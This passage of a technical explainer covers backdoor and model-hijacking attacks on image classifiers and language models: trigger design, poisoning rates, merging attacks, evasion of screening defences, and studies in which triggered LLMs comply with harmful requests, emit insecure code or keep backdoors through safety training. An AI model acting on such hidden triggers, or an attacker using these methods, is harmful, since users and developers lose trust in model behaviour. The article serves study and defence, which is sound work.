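# Backdoor and model-hijacking attacks on machine learning models

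## What backdoors and model hijacking are, and how an attack is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. In a related attack, model hijacking, someone makes a trained model perform a second task without its owner knowing. Both matter to anyone who trains on data gathered by strangers or builds on other people's published models.

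Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, combined six image classifiers into a single model. An attacker had planted a backdoor in one of them, which sorted everyday pictures such as aquarium fish, bears and orchids. The other five, including one that recognised traffic signs, had no backdoor. The combined model labelled 99.06% of traffic-sign images as "stop sign" when they carried a patch covering 1.5% of the image. On images without the patch, it was about as accurate as a combined model with no backdoor.

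The patch here is the trigger, and the label "stop sign" is the target behaviour, the output the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), whose classifier mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs.

For a patch on an image, the trigger has a simple formula. An image x is a grid of pixel values. The attacker picks a pattern δ and a mask m, which is a grid of the same size with a 1 at each pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The triggered image is

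x′ = m ⊙ δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Under the patch, the pattern replaces the photograph; outside it, the photograph stays as it was. The images in the traffic-sign case measured 224 by 224 pixels, so 1.5% comes to about 750 pixels out of 50,176.

Many triggers do not fit that formula. Some bend the whole image slightly, so many papers write T(x) for whatever operation inserts the trigger. Triggers for language models are usually text. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a model that answers questions about capital cities and ignores wrong suggestions from the user. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima. If "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question, the model agrees that the answer is Quito. A trigger need not be a fixed phrase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in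 *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list long text templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a condition on the input instead of a single string.

### Poisoning, adversarial examples and hijacking

Poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data, and a backdoor is one possible result. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes three results in its taxonomy of attacks. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker picked. Backdoor poisoning makes the model err when an input contains a particular pattern, which the attacker can add to almost any input. Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, but a backdoor does not.

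To create an adversarial example, an attacker computes a small change to an input that causes an error in a model that nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues called adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas a backdoor is planted deliberately. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs when the model is used.

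This distinction is blurry, because an attacker can also optimise a patch until it fools a clean model on many different images. Zhang and colleagues found that, when the target class was one model of car, an optimised patch sent 48.35% of images to that class even though none of the six contributed models had a backdoor. Adding the backdoor raised the figure to 96.28%. An attacker could therefore have achieved about half of that success rate without tampering with any model. A backdoor's success rate is most informative when researchers have also tested the same trigger on a clean model.

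In model hijacking, unlike in a backdoor attack, the attacker wants to use the victim's model for a task of their own. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) describes how an attacker could do this for a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The attacker matches each label in their task to a different label the model already uses. After training on examples the attacker has planted, the model still performs its original task. But when the attacker submits a suitably disguised digit, the model returns a label that the attacker can translate into the digit's value. The attacker's task can have no more labels than the original task.

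Salem and colleagues treat a backdoor as a special case of hijacking in which the second task is to output a particular label whenever the trigger is present. That label is usually the same for every input, whereas a hijacker wants an answer that depends on the input. Hijacking also causes different harm, because the model's owner may be held responsible for unknowingly providing an illegal or unethical service, and the attacker gets a working classifier without paying to host it.

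### Base models, fine-tuning and merging

Few people train a large model from scratch. Most start with a base model that someone else has trained on broad data, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for their task.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of compute, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced the most familiar way to reduce this. The method freezes the base weights and, for a given weight matrix, trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of rank 8 have 65,536 in total. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. The thin matrices form an adapter, a small file that people share freely and that others load on top of the same base model.

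Subtract the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights and the result is a task vector, a record of everything the fine-tuning changed. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that such vectors can be added together: put several of them onto the base model and the outcome can do all of the tasks. This is model merging, and it needs no joint training on the tasks' data. Write θ for weights, τ₁ to τₙ for the task vectors, and λ₁ to λₙ for the merging coefficients, the numbers that scale each vector before it goes in. Then

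θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.60 in one fine-tuned model and 0.46 in another, the task vectors at that position are +0.10 and −0.04. With both coefficients at 0.3, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.030 − 0.012 = 0.518. The subtraction is meaningful only if the models share an architecture and a base. Merging methods differ mainly in how they clean up the vectors and set the coefficients. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) traces these methods from plain averaging to schemes that adapt the coefficients.

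A backdoored model's task vector combines the weight changes for the intended task with those for the backdoor. To isolate the backdoor, researchers subtract the weights of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task from the backdoored model's weights. The difference is called the backdoor vector. Merging shrinks the whole task vector, including the backdoor vector, by a coefficient that the attacker does not choose.

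### Where an attacker can get in

Published attacks differ widely in how much power they assume the attacker has. Four attacker positions cover most of the attacks that can affect someone who uses outside data or models.

| Way in | What the attacker controls | What the attacker does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples, and in some cases their labels | The training procedure and the finished weights |
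| Outsourced training | The data, the training settings and the weights handed back | The architecture the customer specified and the customer's private test set |
| Published weights, whether a full model or an adapter | Everything in the file up to the download | The user's own data and any later fine-tuning |
| One contribution to a merge | One fine-tuned model | The other models, the merging method and the coefficients |

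Access to the training data gives an attacker the weakest position, but it is probably the easiest to get. According to Salem and colleagues, it is also all a hijacker needs. Inspecting one's own dataset helps only against attackers in the first row of the table, because in the other three rows the user never handles the attacker's examples. Li and colleagues describe another route, in which the attacker poses as a customer of a fine-tuning service and can upload data and observe outputs but cannot see the weights.

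Once a backdoored model is in use, someone must still get the trigger into an input, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or getting text into a chatbot's prompt. The attacker can skip this step if the trigger is a topic that ordinary users bring up themselves.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers describe nearly every backdoor with two numbers. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target behaviour. For classifiers, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the exact form, which leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway:

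ASR = (triggered inputs from other classes that the model puts in the target class) ÷ (all triggered inputs from other classes)

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 images in ten equal classes. The evaluator excludes the 1,000 images that already belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the model classifies 8,910 of those as the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,910 ÷ 9,000, or 99%.

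Leaving out those 1,000 images matters most when the score is low. Counting them would raise the 99% result only to 99.1%, but it would also give a perfect classifier with no backdoor a score of 10%, just for labelling them correctly. On a task with two equal classes, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, that classifier would score 50%.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, without the trigger. If the same model labels 9,200 of the 10,000 unaltered images correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%. A second model with no backdoor could give the same answer on every one of those images, so the clean results would not show which of the two has the backdoor.

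Real attacks barely change a model's accuracy on clean data. In the experiment with the car as target, Zhang and colleagues found an average clean accuracy over the six tasks of 76.51% for the merged model without a backdoor and 76.55% for the backdoored one. We should expect this, since the attacker is trying to pass an accuracy test. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who accepts a model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on held-out data, and an attacker who makes sure the backdoored model reaches that accuracy.

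A bigger test set doesn't help much either, unless it happens to contain the trigger. Khilar's trigger, "Quartz ledger:", splits into four tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are nearly six billion billion possible four-token sequences.

An ASR is also hard to interpret without a comparison rate. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) also reported the rate for inputs carrying a wrong trigger. That rate should be 0%, since a higher one means the model reacts to patterns other than the attacker's. The comparison is essential for language models, because success can mean that the model fails to refuse a harmful request, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines it, and models sometimes fail to refuse without any trigger. If a model complies with 90% of harmful requests with the trigger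 and 85% without it, the trigger has little effect. *BackdoorLLM* (2024) therefore measures the rate both with and without the trigger.

A hijacking attack is measured by the model's accuracy on the attacker's own task, which corresponds to attack success rate (ASR), and its accuracy on the official task, which corresponds to clean accuracy. The baseline for the attacker's task is chance, which is 10% for ten equally common labels.

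Attacks with the same ASR can pose very different dangers. A 99% ASR shows less if the attacker ran the entire training process than if they only planted 100 examples among 50,000, a poisoning rate of 0.2%. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) recommends that every evaluation state the attacker's assumed position and the poisoning rate beside the two scores. An ASR reported without these details deserves less trust.

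Someone deciding whether to use a model cannot compute its ASR directly, because that requires the trigger, which only the attacker has. A defender can try trigger inversion, using optimisation to search for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger, and then measure the ASR of any pattern found. Even then, a low ASR does not show that the model is free of backdoors. A dormant backdoor does not respond to its own trigger until someone fine-tunes or merges the model, so a test on the downloaded file can miss it. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, also note that an attacker can lower the ASR on purpose, keep a copy of the model, and privately try triggered inputs on it until one works.

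## Backdoors planted through the training data of image and text classifiers

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by altering only some of its training examples. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes, the attacker might pick 500 pictures of ships, cars and other non-birds, put the same small patch in the corner of each, and label them all "bird". The dataset's owner then trains a classifier on the whole collection, including the altered pictures.

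Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, that average is

average loss = (1 − p) × (loss on clean examples) + p × (loss on poisoned examples)

From the clean examples, the model learns to classify a picture by its content. Content doesn't help with the poisoned examples, because a patched ship looks like the thousands of other ships labeled "ship". But all 500 poisoned pictures contain the patch, and the patch always appears with the label "bird". The model can therefore lower both terms by learning to classify by content unless the patch is present, and to predict "bird" when it is. Clean pictures have no patch, so this exception barely lowers accuracy on them.

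The trigger rule is also much simpler than the ordinary one, because the patch is the same every time while birds vary in colour, pose and background. Even very simple classifiers can learn it. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports attack success rates between 96.7% and 100% for methods such as logistic regression and random forests, trained on small pictures of digits and clothing. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that neural networks, too, generally learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones.

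In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) measured a backdoor's effect on images with the trigger and on clean images separately. They put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, gave those images the target label, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more red squares a model had seen in training, the more strongly it gave the target label to images with the square, but the number of squares made no difference to its answers on clean images.

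### BadNets

In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the original images. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the labels and put the copies into the training set. They tried every pairing of a true digit with a different target digit, 90 in all. With the single pixel, the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered test images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

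Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on photographs of US traffic signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb, and 93.7% when it was a flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons in this network that were active only when the trigger was in the picture.

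Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process, and in some runs they had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work, so their results don't show what an attacker can do by changing only the training data. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with an unmodified training procedure and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

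### False labels and correct labels

The basic attack leaves visibly wrong labels, such as "bird" on a patched ship, so anyone who looks at a poisoned image can see the mistake. Turner and colleagues tested how easily a defender could find such images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random 300.

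An attacker can avoid false labels by adding the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, but this alone hardly works. The model can easily classify a correctly labelled picture of a bird without using the trigger, so it learns little about the trigger. When Turner and colleagues added the trigger to a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

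In Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, the attacker alters each image slightly before adding the trigger, so that a separately trained model no longer recognises the subject, although a person still does. The trigger then becomes the easiest way for the model being trained to predict the label. With 75 such images, the attack success rate was above 50% for half of the classes. When Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the model's loss on them stayed high during training, so it had not learned to recognise them by content. Khaddaj and colleagues report that, at a 5% poisoning rate, the trigger cut accuracy from about 87% to 42% when the poisoned images had been altered in this way, but only to 72% when they had not.

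*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, still divides the field into dirty-label attacks, which use false labels, and clean-label attacks, which use correct ones. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often. The attacker also needs a model to compute the alterations, though Turner and colleagues found that one with a different architecture than the target model, trained on a different dataset, can be good enough.

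### What the trigger looks like

A solid patch is the simplest trigger, and an attacker can print it on a sticker. It is also easy to see. A blended trigger instead covers the whole picture faintly:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αδ

Here x is the picture and δ is the pattern, as in the formula for a patch, and α is the strength of the blend. With α = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern value of 50 becomes 185, a change that few people would notice. A warping trigger adds no pattern and instead shifts parts of the picture slightly, as if the photograph were printed on rubber. Other triggers differ from picture to picture, with an algorithm computing the pattern for each input. An attacker who uses one of these must be able to run that algorithm on every input they want misclassified, so they can't use a sticker as the trigger.

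Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested all of these triggers on the CIFAR-10 dataset with the same network. The attack success rate was 100% for a patch, 93.5% for a blend, about 93% for a warp and 99.3% for a pattern that varied by input. They set the poisoning rate separately for each attack, as low as they could while keeping the attack effective, so the figures can't be used to rank the triggers by strength.

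Subtler triggers are more likely to evade detection. SentiNet detects backdoored images by looking for a small region that determines the classifier's output. Using it, Qi and colleagues caught every patched image but only 2.2% of the blended ones and 2.3% of the warped ones.

The trigger in the training data can also be fainter than the one the attacker uses later. Turner and colleagues trained models on images with a corner pattern that changed each pixel by 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, then tested them with the pattern at full strength. Wherever the faint version had succeeded more than 20% of the time, the strong one almost always succeeded. They also found that random cropping and flipping, a routine part of image training, made a trigger in one corner useless. Copying the trigger into all four corners made the attack work again, and cropping and flipping then raised its success rate.

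### How many targets, and how much poison

Besides their attacks with a single target class, Gu and colleagues built an all-to-all version, in which the trigger makes the model read each digit as the next one up. The model must recognise a 3 to label it a 4, so it can't just ignore the content of the image, yet the attack failed on only 0.56% of triggered images. Using many targets also spreads the poisoned examples over all the classes, so no single class grows suspiciously large.

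Poisoning more of the training data brings quickly diminishing returns. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a white 3×3-pixel square as the trigger. Poisoning 1% of the images gave an attack success rate of 91.7%, 5% gave 96.5% and 10% gave 97.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.9% without poisoning, 76.8% with 1% poisoned and 76.2% with 10% poisoned. *RPP* (2026) reports that attacks need less poisoned data when some classes in the dataset are much larger than others.

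If an attacker poisons 1% of a 50,000-image training set, or 500 images, someone who opens 200 images at random should expect to see two poisoned ones, but has about a 13% chance of seeing none and a 40% chance of seeing at most one. A single image of a ship with a trigger patch and the label "bird" may well pass for an ordinary labelling error, since large datasets contain many of those. Two or more images with the same patch would be much stronger evidence of poisoning. If the attacker poisons only 75 images, the inspector has about a 74% chance of seeing none in a sample of 200, and would have to open about 2,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These odds assume that the inspector recognises a poisoned image on sight, which is unlikely if the label is correct and the trigger is faint.

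### Triggers in text

An attacker can blend a pattern faintly into a photograph, but can't do the same with a word in a sentence. The simplest text trigger is a rare or invented word. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The resulting classifier judged positive reviews negative whenever they ended with the signature.

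A signature used as a trigger is easy to find because hardly anyone else writes it and it always comes with the same label. It would rank near the top of a list of the words most strongly tied to that label. When Chen and colleagues summarised the main topics of the 479 reviews their method had flagged, the summary included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews.

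A whole sentence is a less conspicuous trigger. "I watched this with my brother last weekend" could appear in any review, and nobody reading a single example would find it suspicious. But a search for repeated text would easily find the same sentence in several hundred reviews.

The trigger can also be a sentence structure, as in an attack called Hidden Killer. The attacker might rewrite each poisoned review so that it opens with a subordinate clause, as in "When the lights came up, nobody moved" or "If you liked the book, you will enjoy this". These sentences are normal English and share no distinctive word, so counting words or searching for duplicates would turn up nothing, and human readers seldom pay attention to how clauses are arranged. A writing style can also serve as a trigger. However, honest writers use these structures too, so they can activate the backdoor by accident, and clean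 training examples with the same structure weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. Rewriting can also garble the text, and if the labels are false, a careful reader can notice that a glowing review is marked negative.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes "no-overlap" attacks, in which the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words, yet the trained model still gives the answer the attacker chose when those words appear in its input. Searching the training data for a suspicious phrase can't uncover these attacks. Models that process program code are also vulnerable. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

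### Screening the training data

Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, remain the usual starting points for screening. In both, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, including any poisoned examples, and then examines each example's representation, which is the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for it. The model classifies both a real bird and a patched ship as "bird", but for different reasons, so the defender hopes that their representations differ.

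Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take one label at a time. They compute the average representation of all examples with that label and subtract it from each one. Then they find the direction v along which the results vary most. Each example gets an outlier score:

score = ((representation − class average) · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender thinks likely.

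If 5,000 real bird pictures all sit at 0 along v and 500 patched pictures all sit at 10, the class average is 0.91, so each bird picture scores 0.8 and each patched picture scores 82.6. In real data each group is spread out, and the method works only if the gap between the groups is large compared with that spread. Tran and colleagues proved that separation is guaranteed if the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. Small amounts of poison are harder to find because the gap needed for this guarantee grows as ε shrinks, from about 7.7σ at a 10% share to about 24.5σ at 1%.

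When the target class in CIFAR-10 contained 250 or 500 poisoned images, the method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst of the main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. Retraining on the remaining data still lowered the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

In activation clustering, Chen and colleagues also examine one label at a time. They compress each example's representation to ten numbers, then sort the examples into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm. K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. The quick way is to compare their sizes, since clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, while poison formed a small separate group. A slower and more reliable way is to train a new model without the suspect group and see how it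 labels those examples. If it labels most of the suspect "birds" as ships, they are probably patched ships. Chen and colleagues identified the poison with nearly 100% accuracy in digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Clustering the raw digit images instead of a network's representations gave only 58.6%.

### Where screening fails

Both methods assume that the model's internal representations of poisoned examples differ from those of clean ones, and that poisoned examples are a minority of their class. The comparison by Qi and colleagues shows how often these assumptions fail. The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each method found, averaged over three runs.

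| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, false labels (BadNets) | 100% | 100% |
| Faint blend | 91.8% | 65.6% |
| Warp | 87.2% | 94.8% |
| Pattern that varies by input | 68.0% | 0% |
| Correct labels (Turner and colleagues' attack) | 58.7% | 0% |
| Patch designed to avoid separation | 1.1% | 0% |

The attack in the last row uses cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These images keep the trigger from becoming an overwhelming signal to the model, so the poisoned images no longer stand apart from the rest. The attack success rate was 100% before screening and 99.8% after either method. Correctly labelled poison had already proved hard to detect in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where spectral signatures flagged 135 of 800 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones, and for most pairs of classes none of the 135 was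 poisoned.

Defences don't always catch even the basic attack. When Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10 with false labels, the trigger cut accuracy to 19.9%. Accuracy with the trigger was 19.7% after activation clustering and retraining, and 31.0% after spectral signatures. Results depend heavily on the trigger, the network and the settings. *BackdoorBench* (2024) ran 11,492 evaluations of 12 attacks against 16 defences because earlier results could not be compared.

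Too much poison can also defeat the screens. In Tamang's test at a 10% poisoning rate, activation clustering flagged nothing, and the spectral scores ranked a poisoned image above a clean one only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the poison was in one class, which held 5,000 real examples and 5,000 poisoned ones. Clustering probably found nothing because Tamang's version ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its class. Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but the earlier example suggests a reason. With equal numbers of pictures at 0 and at 10, the average is 5 and every picture scores 25, so the scores cannot separate the two groups. Counting the labels would have worked better here, since the target class had 10,000 images and the other nine had about 4,400 each.

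False alarms are also common. Qi and colleagues' spectral screen flagged 15.0% of the images in CIFAR-10 with no poison in it, and 39.1% in a set of German traffic signs. In five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point, Tamang's clustering flagged nothing in three and about 3% of the images in the other two. A flagged image is therefore worth inspecting, but the flag is only weak evidence of an attack.

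Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no screen can work without assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct, and the trained model leaned towards "cat" for images of anything wearing a hat. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a tennis ball works as a trigger for the class "tennis ball" without tampering. Their own method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. It restored accuracy on triggered images to at least 83% in all eight tests, but they trained 100,000 models for each test.

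Qi and colleagues found a less demanding way to separate the two rules. Their confusion training mixes the suspect data with a small set of trusted pictures, which are given random wrong labels and weighted heavily. This destroys the model's ability to classify by content but leaves the trigger rule intact, since no trusted picture contains the trigger. The method then flags the examples whose given labels the model still predicts. It found at least 94% of the poisoned examples in every attack they tried, including 96.0% for the patch designed to avoid separation. It needs clean examples from a source the defender trusts, though a few hundred to 2,000 were enough for CIFAR-10.

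*SCR* (November 2026) presents a newer screen and covers twelve attacks, some with false labels and some with correct ones, including attacks that use cover images. Its comparison includes SPECTRE, an older refinement of spectral signatures, which was given the target class and the number of poisoned examples in advance. Someone who has just downloaded a dataset knows neither, so a screen's published detection rate can be higher than the rate they would get.

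## Backdoors planted through the training data of large language models

An attacker can train a backdoored large language model to show almost any behaviour, because the model writes free text. A poisoned image classifier can only choose among its existing labels, such as "bird" or "ship". Researchers have planted backdoors that make models write gibberish, insecure code or hostile opinions, or answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Free text has no single correct label to check against, so each target behaviour needs its own measure of success.

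Insecure code is probably the hardest of these to notice. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who lets a model complete the function that displays a web page. A clean model suggests the web framework's own function, which neutralises any code a visitor has typed in. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model suggests a function from another library that lacks this protection, so a malicious visitor can run scripts in other people's browsers. Both suggestions are valid code and suit the context. The attacker can also poison the model without a backdoor, by training it to make the insecure suggestion to everyone who writes such a function. A security test can find this more easily because the tester doesn't have to guess a trigger.

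### Pre-training, instruction and preference data

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In instruction tuning, it learns from example requests paired with good answers. Developers then often collect preference data by having people mark the better of two answers to the same request. They can use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

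Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, review attacks on all three kinds of data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data could plant backdoors with several different targets. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make the T5 model treat words and phrases the attacker chose as negative. If the phrase is a company's name, anyone who mentions the company sets off the backdoor.

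*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) describes an attack through preference data, in which an attacker working as an annotator can add a trigger to harmful requests and mark the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model then learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and the language model learns from those scores to produce such answers. The attacker never writes a training example for the language model itself, but both models must learn the backdoor for the attack to work. *PoisonBench* (2024) found that attacks also work on direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

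### A fixed number of documents

Larger models generally train on more text, so an attacker who has to poison a fixed percentage of it needs more documents as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

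Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that the test used 300 clean excerpts, each with and without the trigger at the end.

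The researchers measured success by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a language model gives to each of the n tokens in turn, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n)

Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse. A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50.

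With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack worked on models of every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. With 100 documents, it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The last column below shows how many such documents would make up 0.1% of the training text.

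| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Poisoned documents this rare are impractical to find by reading a sample of the data. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set holds about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million is poisoned. A reviewer would have to read about 3.1 million documents chosen at random for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

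A fixed number of poisoned documents may be enough because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more ordinary text gives the model little evidence against the attacker's rule. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples. This makes their main result harder to interpret, because model size and the amount of clean text mostly grew together. Extra clean text might weaken a backdoor while a larger model learns it more easily, so the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the data separate these effects, but only for the two smaller models and over a fourfold range of data. Developers often train small models on far more than 40 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study.

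The researchers then tried a different target on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued training a half-trained copy on data in which the text switched from English to German after a three-word trigger. The share of poisoned examples varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many the model had seen. When many poisoned examples fell in the same training step, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because the model has to update its weights several times to learn the behaviour. When some steps contained only poisoned examples, a high success rate took four such steps, or about 4,100 examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one target and one way of mixing the data.

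### Fine-tuning and continued clean training

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The training data combined harmless instructions with two equal sets of harmful questions, one with the trigger and harmful answers, the other with no trigger and refusals. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger. It refused all of those without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but wrong one.

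They fitted a formula to these results, where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so the slow growth in the number of poisoned examples matters more than the exact counts.

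GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed more poisoned examples. Making it switch to German with an attack success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 of them, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, made a bigger difference than dataset size. With 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

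Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Pythia's attack success rate (ASR) started near 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, with each further drop taking longer than the last. The model also soon stopped reacting to similar but wrong triggers, which made the backdoor more precise. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples brought the ASR close to zero when all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning.

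Training directly against the target behaviour worked much faster. Training on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But a defender must guess the target behaviour before writing such examples. Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, but they are unlikely to think to train against an unexpected change of language. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors can also survive safety training, particularly in larger models.

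### From gibberish to more useful attacks

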